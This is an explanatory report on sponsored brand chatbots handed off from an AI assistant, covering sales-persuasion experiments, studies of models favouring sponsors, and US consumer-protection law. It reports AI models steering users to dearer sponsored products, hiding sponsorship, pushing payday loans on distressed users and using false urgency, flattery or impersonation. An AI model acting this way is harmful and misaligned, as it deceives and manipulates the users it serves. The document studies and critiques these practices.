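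Getting people to buy at all is harder than changing which product they pick. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, and nobody paid for it. On the shopping platform, where people spent their own money and could leave without buying, the chatbot produced about one extra buyer for every 75 people. Those people already had a question about a product, so an agent that tries to sell a meal kit to someone who wanted a recipe might do worse.

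The very low detection scores would probably be higher for sponsored agents, because most people who click a mattress company's card will know that somebody is selling to them. But they may not notice the agent steering them from one model to another, and the two-product and investment experiments suggest that noticing would only partly protect them.

Labels will probably continue to have little effect on most users, who have just clicked an ad and so learn little from a label. A plain statement of whom the chatbot works for could still help the minority who think they are talking to the assistant, but averaging over all users could hide this benefit. If 20% of users were confused and the statement halved the chatbot's influence on them alone, its average influence would fall by only 10%, probably too small a change to detect in a trial the size of the book experiment.

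None of these experiments gave people independent advice before the sales talk began. That advice could make shoppers more trusting of the next chatbot, or it could give them something to check the agent's claims against. Independent advice is an imperfect standard, though. *The price of advice*, by Zac and Gal, studied real purchases made with AI recommendations. According to ProMarket's summary, it found that chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, without clearly better quality. A lesser-known company's agent could sometimes offer a better deal than the assistant's first suggestion, but the shopper would have to compare the two to find out.

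## Manipulative designs at the handoff and in the sales chat

A brand agent earns nothing when it sells a mattress. It tries to sell because the company that wrote its instructions makes money from sales, and that company may have paid for the shopper's visit before the chat began. If it pays for each click, its advertising bill for every mattress sold is:

cost per sale = price per click / share of clickers who buy

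In an invented example, a mattress company pays $3 per click and 3% of clickers buy, so each sale costs $100 in advertising. If pushier chatbot instructions raised that share to 4%, the advertising cost per sale would fall to $75, and the company would sell a third more mattresses to the same number of visitors. A company that pays by the click gains from turning more clicks into sales, unless the pushiness loses it more money through returns and bad reviews.

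Other kinds of payment encourage other behaviour. A comparison site paid for each lead has more reason to get the shopper's email address than to make a sale. A business on commission earns more if the shopper picks the $1,100 model. A platform that charges by the click is paid before the agent's first message, whereas one that charged by the sale would profit from every tactic that led to a purchase. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, quoted by Futurism, thinks manipulative design is a particular risk "where agents optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives".

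A company can end up with a manipulative sales agent without anyone intending it. For example, a marketing team might try two sets of instructions each month and keep whichever produces more sales. After a year, the agent could be very pushy.

### What a business may not order a model to do

A company usually instructs its agent through a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message. Model makers train their models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with what the user types, which helps stop a shopper from talking a mattress seller's agent into a 90% discount. Maier, Sopa and colleagues point out in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) that the same training also leads an agent to follow a sponsor's instructions when they work against the user.

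OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. A business can limit the topics its agent discusses and give it a name and a manner. By default, the model should not mislead users with false statements or by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also gives businesses more say than users, but it lists protections that a business cannot remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions.

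Under these rules, a mattress company could instruct its agent to discuss only its own products. An agent built on Claude should then tell a shopper who asks about a rival that it can't help with that. The company could not instruct the agent to say that a sale that runs all month ends tonight. Many real instructions would be harder to judge. "Emphasise back support when describing the premium range" is ordinary marketing, but an agent that follows it could leave the shopper believing that the $900 model would hurt their back.

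Both documents describe how the makers want their models to behave. Researchers have to test whether the models behave that way when a business tells them to sell.

### Models in a seller's role

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. In the first experiment, each model could recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

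In the second experiment, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The table gives results for five of the newer models. Its last two columns cover only the replies that brought up the sponsored flight, and the ranges show how results varied across customers and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Praised it more than the flight requested | Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship |
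|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok promoted the sponsor hardest and disclosed it most often. A platform that tested models on only one of these behaviours could easily choose a model that did badly on the other.

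The researchers detected no false statements about either flight's features. When models brought up a sponsored flight, they left out the price in about 21% of replies and, on average, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%. Most of the price omissions came from older or weaker models.

Customers who seemed well off fared worse. Models recommended the dearer flight to them 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poor. To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission, then fitted this equation:

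log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × dearer price

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. An extra $300 for a mattress is 15% of a shopper's wealth if they have $2,000, but 0.15% if they have $200,000. A model with a positive β would therefore recommend the more expensive mattress more readily to the richer shopper. This protects people with little money, but a shopper who mentions being a surgeon may get worse advice.

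Telling a model to put customers first did not always help. Many models changed as intended, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight in almost every case, often recommending it more than 90% of the time even when the researchers had told them to act only for the customer. A platform that adds such a line to every advertiser's instructions would need to test its effect on the model.

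Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials of each. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively. Asking for a table works because the model has data on both flights. A mattress company's agent may have data only on its own mattresses, so the shopper would do better to request the table from the original assistant.

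Their results for harmful products were worse. When told to promote payday lenders, the ten models did so to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These counts come from keyword matching, so they include a few replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it, but a manual check put such errors below 2%. OpenAI's placement rules should keep ads out of conversations about serious financial hardship, so a user like this would be less likely to encounter a Sponsored Agent.

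The exact rates in such studies deserve some caution. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the replies ran out of space for its answer, and a rate that should have been about 65% came out as 4.7%. Neither study tested models released after early 2026. The booking assistant could also choose between rival companies' flights, which a brand agent cannot do.

Those models had only received instructions to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effect of training a model on what sells. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing pitches for 1,024 electronics products, and 20 simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches. A second also taught them to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 other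 products.

| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model, relative to 50% | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.26 points | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | +5.93 points | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.08 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | +0.52 points | 1.27% |

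In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative rise, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. One misleading pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description had not mentioned the material. The results show that misrepresentation can increase even when nobody rewards it and the instructions ask for truthfulness. They don't show a consistent trade-off between honesty and sales, because Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold barely better. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

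Developers can now measure how well a model sells. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,805 sales conversations in English and Chinese, which scores how well a model conducts the sale and how likely the simulated customer seems to buy. A developer who trained for a high score would need a separate test of whether the customer should have bought. Tannenbaum, whose company trained its sales agent on commercial conversations, had separate checks for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers and pressure tactics. The low rate of pressure in his trial suggests that training a model to sell need not make it pushy if the developer also checks for pressure.

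### Which tactics people notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to compare chatbot replies in eleven scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern. The patterns fell into five groups: distorting what users believe, prolonging their use, steering their decisions, extracting private information, and hiding where an answer came from. Participants explained which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed manipulative, and who was responsible.

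Study participants readily noticed invasions of privacy, an overconfident tone and signs of a commercial agenda. They often accepted flattery, politeness and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. Most resisted the tactics they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred some of them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. A shopper would probably notice less than the participants did, because participants could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one and a shopper sees only the agent's reply.

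*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) describes a browser tool that warns users about dark patterns in a chat through an animated dog. The tool classifies each message with its own model, so it does not depend on the chatbot to report itself. In an experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. A control group had no tool. The other four groups either learned about dark patterns beforehand or got a warning when one appeared, and two of these groups also had to respond before continuing.

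In all five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Without the tool, people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. No other version of the tool had a significant effect. The rate was 63.0% with the version that showed the same warnings but required a response.

The successful warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages or report more awareness. Each group had about 30 people, so the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a well-timed warning could help shoppers who would never describe the agent as manipulative. A brand agent would be a difficult case for the tool. One of the five patterns it looks for is favouring a brand, which a mattress company's agent does in nearly every message, and people tend to start ignoring warnings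 they see all the time.

### Entering the chat

An ad can look like a follow-up question suggested by the assistant. Under the assistant's advice about foam and springs, a shopper might see "Which mattress is best for a sore back?" If the shopper clicks it, the company's agent replies, "For a sore back, I'd recommend our $1,100 model." Dappier already sells sponsored questions in publishers' chatbots, and Shi and colleagues cite reports of a conversational search service piloting "sponsored follow-up questions". No published study appears to have measured how many people mistake such a question for the assistant's own. That mistake is less likely with ChatGPT's card, which shows a company's name and logo.

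Users can also mistake unpaid suggestions for ads. When ChatGPT suggested apps from brands such as Peloton and Target, users thought they were seeing ads, though OpenAI said it was not testing any at the time. OpenAI switched the suggestions off, and a senior executive admitted that the company "fell short", according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI backtracks on app suggestions in ChatGPT amid ad confusion*. If people can't tell from a suggestion's appearance whether someone paid for it, they have to rely on the label.

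After the click, the brand agent might copy the assistant's name, look or tone. If a shopper asks, "Are you still ChatGPT?", the agent might answer, "I'm your sleep assistant, here to keep helping." This is only a possibility for Sponsored Agents, but in the Alexa survey almost nobody recognised that a skill built to sound like Amazon's own came from a third party. OpenAI says it may remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice closely enough for users to think the ad is part of the product. That policy restrains the mattress company, but OpenAI provides the window in which the agent appears, so it largely decides how much the two chats look alike.

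### During the chat

The agent can present a sales pitch as neutral advice. The shopper asks, "Which one would you buy?" and the agent replies, "Going purely by what you've told me, the $1,100 model is right for you." But the agent has considered only one company's mattresses, and it may be following an order to promote that model. Researchers have tested this in the flight study and in the hidden version of the book experiment, but with chatbots that choose among several sellers' products. If the chat is clearly labeled, the shopper has a reason to doubt the agent's neutrality, but may still believe it is neutral among the company's own models.

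Leaving things out is harder to judge. When the shopper asks, "Does anyone make something similar for less?" the agent might say, "Ours is excellent value for this level of support." Most people wouldn't expect a shop to advertise its rivals, so an agent that doesn't mention them is manipulative mainly when the shopper has asked directly or thinks it has compared the whole market. It is worse for the agent to leave out a drawback, such as the mattress's tendency to sag under heavier sleepers. The missing prices in the flight study are tested examples of this kind of omission.

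To check sales chats, a platform would have to separate omissions from lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives a service agent a reason to push store credit on customers, then has another model grade the transcript. The grader can record a false claim only by quoting words from the agent that contradict a policy fact. It separately records whether the agent mentioned that a card refund was available. A platform could adapt this method to grade mattress chats, using the company's product pages as the facts.

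An agent can also steer shoppers by choosing which questions to ask. If it asks in detail about back pain and never about money, the conversation will lead to the premium range. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this kind of influence, but with synthetic shopping agents instead of people, so the effect on real shoppers remains unknown.

False urgency is common in older forms of online selling. Shi and colleagues cite an audit that found thousands of dark patterns across about 11,000 shopping websites, and false urgency is among the types researchers have documented on such sites. A countdown timer on a web page puts the same pressure on everybody, but a chat agent can wait until the shopper hesitates. When the shopper says, "I'd like to sleep on it," the agent can answer, "I can only hold this price for another ten minutes." Tannenbaum's agent had instructions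 and filters against false urgency, invented reviews and "confirmshaming" (making customers feel bad about saying no). His trial therefore shows that a company can largely prevent these tactics, but not how often an unrestricted agent would use them.

Flattery may be the hardest tactic to notice. For example, a shopper might say, "I think I want a firm one," and the agent might reply, "You clearly know your mattresses, and our firm $1,100 model is made for people like you." In the AI Watchdog experiment, people flagged 4.0% of the messages that flattered them or agreed too eagerly. Yet they followed the chatbot's recommendation 77.0% of the time, the highest rate for any pattern. Those conversations were about travel and work, but a sales agent could use the same praise.

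Agents may also ask for contact details before they are needed. For example, a shopper might ask, "How long is the trial period?" and the agent might reply, "I'd love to send you the full terms. What's your email address?" even though it could answer from the company's website. Kaziukėnas saw lead forms in OpenAI's tools in July, and 최 reports that businesses can now follow up leads from ChatGPT ads in HubSpot, a customer relationship management system. There is no public evidence that any Sponsored Agent withholds answers to get an address. Shoppers might resist this tactic more than flattery, since the people in Shi and colleagues' study readily noticed invasions of privacy.

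### Leaving the chat

A seller has little to gain if its brand agent sends shoppers back to the assistant for a second opinion. If a shopper asks, "How do I get back to my other chat?" the agent could, hypothetically, reply, "Happy to help! First, shall we compare your two favourites?" The agent could only delay the shopper, because the original conversation is still in ChatGPT and OpenAI controls the buttons that lead to it. A badly placed button would affect every advertiser's visitors, even those whose agent gave clear directions.

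The agent might also keep inviting the shopper back. For example, the shopper says, "No thanks, I've decided against it," and the agent answers, "No problem! Shall I let you know if the price drops this weekend?" Making such an offer once is polite, but researchers on dark patterns call it nagging when the offer is repeated after a refusal, a practice long established on websites and in apps. No study appears to have tested nagging in a sponsored chat, and OpenAI has not described any way for a Sponsored Agent to contact someone who has left. A company with the shopper's email address could continue the conversation by email, where OpenAI couldn't see it.

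### The critics and the case that the worst is already blocked

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, thinks AI agents will make it easier for companies to exploit what they know about people. In its October 2026 publication *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, Ben Winters wrote that agents are a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", because they get more data, trust and access with even less responsibility. Surveillance pricing means using information about individual customers to decide what each of them pays. For example, if the shopper says they have $900 to spend, the mattress agent could withhold a discount code that it would have offered to someone with $700.

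Winters's criticism covers AI agents in general, and no one has shown that a Sponsored Agent sets prices this way. If its prices come from a product feed, everyone should see the same list price, though the company could still choose who hears about a discount. Companies can also be held responsible for what their chatbots say. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada eventually had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

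The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* doubted that advertisers would be satisfied with a clearly labelled box when ChatGPT's strength is personalised conversation. Sponsored Agents partly confirm this doubt, since they give advertisers a personalised conversation as well as a box. But the center worried about ads becoming part of ChatGPT's own answers, and the sponsored chat is separate from those.

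Defenders can point out that users reach a Sponsored Agent only by clicking a labelled ad, and that OpenAI says it labels the chat too. OpenAI's policies prohibit deceptive ads, including unfounded claims about prices and competitors, and ban advertisers from impersonating other businesses. If enforced, these rules should stop the crudest designs, such as an ad that pretends to come from ChatGPT or a scam shop that takes payment and delivers nothing.

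The reply is less convincing about what happens inside the chat. OpenAI's content standards cover "all ad assets, including copy, images or video, and landing pages", but the policy does not mention Sponsored Agents or specify whether an agent's messages count as ad assets. It also bars ads from linking directly to messaging chats, which presumably refers to services outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI reviews an ad's text and landing page before the ad runs, but an agent writes new messages for each shopper. A reviewer could approve harmless instructions and still miss what the agent says when someone hesitates to spend $1,100. OpenAI would be better placed to catch this than a platform that sends people to an outside website, because the sales chat takes place in its own product, where it could check the replies automatically. The policy says that OpenAI continues to monitor ads using user feedback,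 automated metrics and quality evaluations, but it doesn't say whether people or software read the sponsored chats.

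## What United States law requires

The main federal law against misleading sales chats is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. No federal statute specifically requires a brand agent to disclose that it is an AI or whom it works for, so the legality of a handoff depends mostly on whether it misleads people. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a misled shopper who wanted to sue would have to use state law.

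### How the deception rule applies to a handoff

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they do. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies this test to ads that resemble other content. An ad that misleads people about its source can be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. A seller's accurate description of a mattress could therefore break the law if shoppers thought the assistant had written it.

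In the clear version of the mattress handoff, the card carries the company's name and the word "Sponsored", and the line "This chatbot works for the mattress company" stays on screen throughout the chat. In the weak version, the shopper clicks the question "Which mattress is best for a sore back?" below the assistant's answer, with "Partner" next to it in pale grey. The chat that opens looks like the assistant's, and "Sponsored" appears once, above the greeting.

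The FTC judges an ad by its *net impression*, the overall message people take from it. In a 1996 case, it objected to a bookseller's mailed ad that looked like a review torn from a magazine, with a ripped edge and a sticky note reading "Try this. It works! J." It later challenged weight-loss ads disguised as news reports. In one of those cases, it considered the format deceptive even though some of the pages had "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

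The clear version would probably pass this test. The FTC's example is an ad that shows a sports car and invites people to come and drive it, which most people would recognise as an ad even in a news feed. The weak version would probably fail, because its grey label is much like the small-print "Advertorial". The company could not defend itself by showing that most shoppers had understood, since misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. The FTC's "Blurred Lines" experiments suggest that such minorities are common.

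A disclosure also has to come before the user clicks. The FTC says that identifying an ad afterwards does not cure a misleading impression that led to the click. So the "Sponsored" above the greeting in the weak version comes too late, however large the type, and a well-labelled chat can't make up for a vague card.

The FTC's infomercial cases suggest that one early notice may not be enough. In nearly all of them, the FTC required the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" at the start of the programme and again whenever viewers heard how to order. These requirements bound only the companies involved. The equivalent in a chat would be a notice beside each checkout link repeating whom the agent works for, which could help shoppers who had forgotten.

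The timing rule is related to an older one about *misleading door openers*. In the 1970s, an encyclopedia company's salespeople got into homes by posing as researchers or by offering to deliver gifts. The FTC ordered them to show a card explaining their purpose before they went in. The FTC's view is that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The handoff in the weak version could therefore be illegal even if the agent explains in its third message that it works for the mattress company and the shopper then buys with full knowledge. The clear version avoids this problem because the shopper knows who is selling before the conversation begins.

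A harder case is a clearly labelled ad card that opens a chat resembling the assistant's. The shopper knows they clicked an ad but may believe the assistant is answering their questions about it. This could be deceptive, because the FTC's policy statement covers false impressions about who is speaking. But most of its examples involve people who did not realise they were dealing with an ad or a seller, and none involves a conversation in which the speaker changes.

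The company might also argue that its label was immaterial, citing the experiments in which disclosure barely changed what people chose. This argument seems weak because the FTC generally presumes that a false claim of independence is material, and it considers the decision to interact with an ad as well as the decision to buy. A shopper who would not have opened the chat if they had known whose it was has therefore been affected, regardless of which mattress they buy.

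### What the FTC has said about chatbots

The FTC's most direct guidance on ads in chatbots was *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 staff blog post by Michael Atleson, a lawyer in its advertising division. Atleson warned that people could easily believe a chatbot "understands them and is on their side". He told companies to separate paid from unpaid material in anything generative AI produces. He also wrote that people should know when a response steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship, and whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

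Atleson also discussed unfairness, which Section 5 bans separately from deception. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfairness rule could matter when a chat is clearly labelled but the agent manipulates the shopper. A false deadline would already count as deceptive. Flattery would be difficult to challenge under either rule, because it may contain no false claim and the shopper can close the chat.

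The post has probably disappeared from the FTC's website. Common Dreams, citing Wired, reported that in March 2025 the agency removed four years of business guidance, including material on AI. Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft* put the number of deleted posts at more than 300. Staff posts only explain how Section 5 might apply, so deleting them did not change the law. The deletions may indicate, however, that the FTC's current leaders have other priorities. The 2015 statement carries more weight because the commissioners issued it. The FTC's announcement of it was still online in August 2026.

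In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that could cover commercial steering, although that was not its target. In a summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. Its example was a company trying to comply with Colorado's AI law. The proposal followed a presidential executive order. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the proposal's central idea, that steering a system "toward unexpected objectives" is likely to deceive. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answers they can, so secretly steering the answers breaks that promise.

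That reasoning applies to payments at least as well as to state laws. If an assistant recommended the $1,100 mattress because its maker had paid, the company running the assistant would be pursuing an objective the shopper did not expect. A brand agent that openly works for the mattress company is different, because the shopper expects it to sell. In the weak version of the handoff, however, the shopper is given a sales pitch when expecting advice.

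Under the proposal, companies could avoid deception by disclosing what they are doing. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service would not suffice. The FTC also distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by a model's technical limits. It would be less concerned about an agent that accidentally misstated the length of a trial period than about one steered to exaggerate it. However, a false statement about a product can violate Section 5 without any intent to deceive.

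Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, they argued that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Comments closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing them. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

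### Investigations, letters and bills

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over advertising in a chat assistant. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Snap, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC's main concern was children and teenagers. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). Both inquiries began before OpenAI launched Sponsored Agents, but either could lead to questions about advertising.

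Senator Edward Markey's January 2026 warning to OpenAI was one of seven letters to technology companies. According to *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement* (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026), he asked OpenAI whether any advertising deal would influence how it trained ChatGPT or what ChatGPT recommended. He asked the other six companies to explain how users would tell advertising from neutral conversation. Markey was worried about ads placed within a chatbot's replies that look identical to them. Sponsored Agents don't do this because they have their own chat.

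The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House in August, is the bill that best fits a handoff. It would require a company to disclose when its chatbot generates a response using a system prompt, data source or training data that a third party has supplied or funded under a commercial deal. This seems to describe a Sponsored Agent, since the mattress company writes the instructions and OpenAI apparently supplies the model.

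The disclosure would have to appear with the paid content or before it, explain the type of commercial relationship, and be visible without scrolling. A single "Sponsored" at the top of a long chat would therefore not be enough. The disclosure would also have to remain if the user saved or shared the conversation. Users could ask whether any response they had received involved a commercial deal, and companies could not have a chatbot deny a deal that existed.

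The bill might work less well for brand agents built on the Ad Context Protocol. The bill covers companies that deploy or operate an AI tool with more than 50,000 monthly users. Under the protocol, the seller can run its own agent while the assistant only relays messages. A seller such as a mattress company might have too few users to qualify, and its own system prompt would not come from a third party. The assistant's operator could argue that it had not generated the replies, though a court might disagree if the operator was paid to show them. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly covering messages that an assistant relays.

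Under the House bill, anyone injured by a violation could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000, whichever was greater, and a court could increase the award if the company had acted knowingly. If 10,000 people could each show an injury from the same bad label, the platform might owe up to $10 million before any increase. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, supports the bill by citing a study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights. If this is the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, the claim is a little strong, because several models favoured the sponsor half the time or less.

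Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that focuses on AI disclosure. It would require chatbots to tell users of any age that they are not human, at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals. The disclosure rules do not cover sponsorship, so they would not help the mattress shopper.

Other parts of the Senate bill would be more useful to the shopper. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from persistently urging people to continue after they have tried to leave. They would also need clear consent to keep or share a conversation for most purposes beyond providing the service. Even with consent, they could not do so if the conversation involved a major health or financial decision. But the bill exempts chatbots that give only "predetermined or contextualized replies" and can't discuss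 anything outside a narrow purpose, so a company whose agent talked only about mattresses might claim the exemption.

Another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would ban using children's and teenagers' personal data to target ads at them. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, it would still allow some age-appropriate advertising. OpenAI's existing rule against showing ads to minors is stricter.

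Magaziner's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB5117* (2026) lists the Kelly and Justice bill as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

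### State chatbot laws

States have gone further than Congress, but mostly on AI disclosure. California's bot law, sections 17940 to 17943 of its Business and Professions Code, took effect in 2019. It bans misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the conversation and get them to buy something. A company is not liable if it clearly discloses that it is using a bot. The law could apply to a mattress company that passed off its chatbot as "Sophie from the sleep team", but it does not protect a shopper who knows they are talking to a bot and thinks it is ChatGPT.

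Maine's 2025 law is broader because it doesn't require intent to deceive. It requires a business to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were. Utah generally requires a business to answer honestly when a consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI. The table compares these laws with more specialised ones.

| State law | What it covers | AI disclosure | Sponsor disclosure |
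|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots (2019) | Bots used to sell or to influence votes | Protects the business from liability | No |
| Utah, generative AI (2024, amended 2025) | Consumer transactions | When the consumer clearly asks; at the outset in some high-risk professional services | No |
| Maine, chatbots (2025) | Trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | No |
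| New York, AI companions (2025) | Companion chatbots, but not customer service bots | At the start and every three hours | No |
| California, companion chatbots (2026) | Companion chatbots, but not customer service bots | If a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human | No |
| New York, synthetic performers (2026) | Ads with realistic AI-generated performers | The ad must disclose the synthetic performer | No |
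| Utah, mental health chatbots (2025) | Chatbots that offer something like therapy | Before use and when the user asks | Yes, for ads in the conversation |

The years show when the laws took effect. New York's rule on performers would not affect a text-only mattress agent like Sophie, but it could apply if the company gave the agent a lifelike face and had it speak in a video.

Utah's mental health law is the only one in the table that requires chatbots to disclose sponsors. If a therapy chatbot recommended a particular mattress to someone with insomnia, it would have to identify the recommendation as an advertisement and disclose any deal with the manufacturer. Legislators could extend the same rule to general-purpose assistants and the agents they hand users to.

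Shoppers misled about a sponsor may still have a claim under a state's general consumer protection law. These laws typically ban deceptive business practices, much as Section 5 does, and many let consumers sue. Even in California, a company that disclosed that its agent was a bot could face a claim for making the agent look like the assistant.

### Who is responsible for a false statement

Suppose the mattress company's agent tells a shopper they can return the mattress within 200 nights. The real limit is 100, and the company refuses to take the mattress back on night 150. The shopper could blame the company, whose agent made the promise, or the platform, whose model may have written it.

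A Canadian ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports holding the company responsible. When Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot said customers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page on Air Canada's website that ruled out such claims after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

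By the same reasoning, the mattress company could not avoid liability by pointing to a returns page with the correct limit. The ruling does not bind American courts, but Utah's AI law similarly bars businesses from defending against consumer protection claims by saying that generative AI made the statement. Air Canada's chatbot ran on the airline's own site, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a platform like ChatGPT would share liability.

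OpenAI tries to settle that question through its advertising terms. The advertiser is "solely responsible" for its campaign, including its instructions and any AI-generated outputs the advertising service delivers. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over its materials or instructions. OpenAI does not guarantee that the outputs are accurate, and it limits its total liability to what the advertiser paid in the previous six months. If the mattress company had paid OpenAI $20,000 in that period and the false promise cost it $150,000 in refunds, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. It might get nothing, since OpenAI accepts no liability for features it identifies as beta. The terms do not mention Sponsored Agents by name, and OpenAI's separate terms for optional advertising tools override these terms where they conflict.

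These terms only divide responsibility between OpenAI and the advertiser. They don't prevent the FTC or a shopper from taking legal action against OpenAI, and the strongest case would probably concern the label. The terms let OpenAI decide how to label and present ads but make the advertiser guarantee that its campaign meets legal disclosure requirements, so the mattress company is guaranteeing something it doesn't control. The FTC is unlikely to excuse OpenAI because of this arrangement, since FTC staff addressed their guidance on labeling paid search results to the search engines themselves.

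OpenAI's liability for the false promise is less clear. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. If the agent copied the 200 nights from an old page on the company's website, OpenAI could argue that the company provided the information. If the model made up the number, that argument would be much weaker. American courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects text that an online service's own model writes.

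The shopper would have to prove what the agent said, no matter who is responsible for it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's promise. A shopper who relies on a brand agent's statement about returns would be wise to keep one too, because the company's website may say something different.

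## What European Union and British law requires

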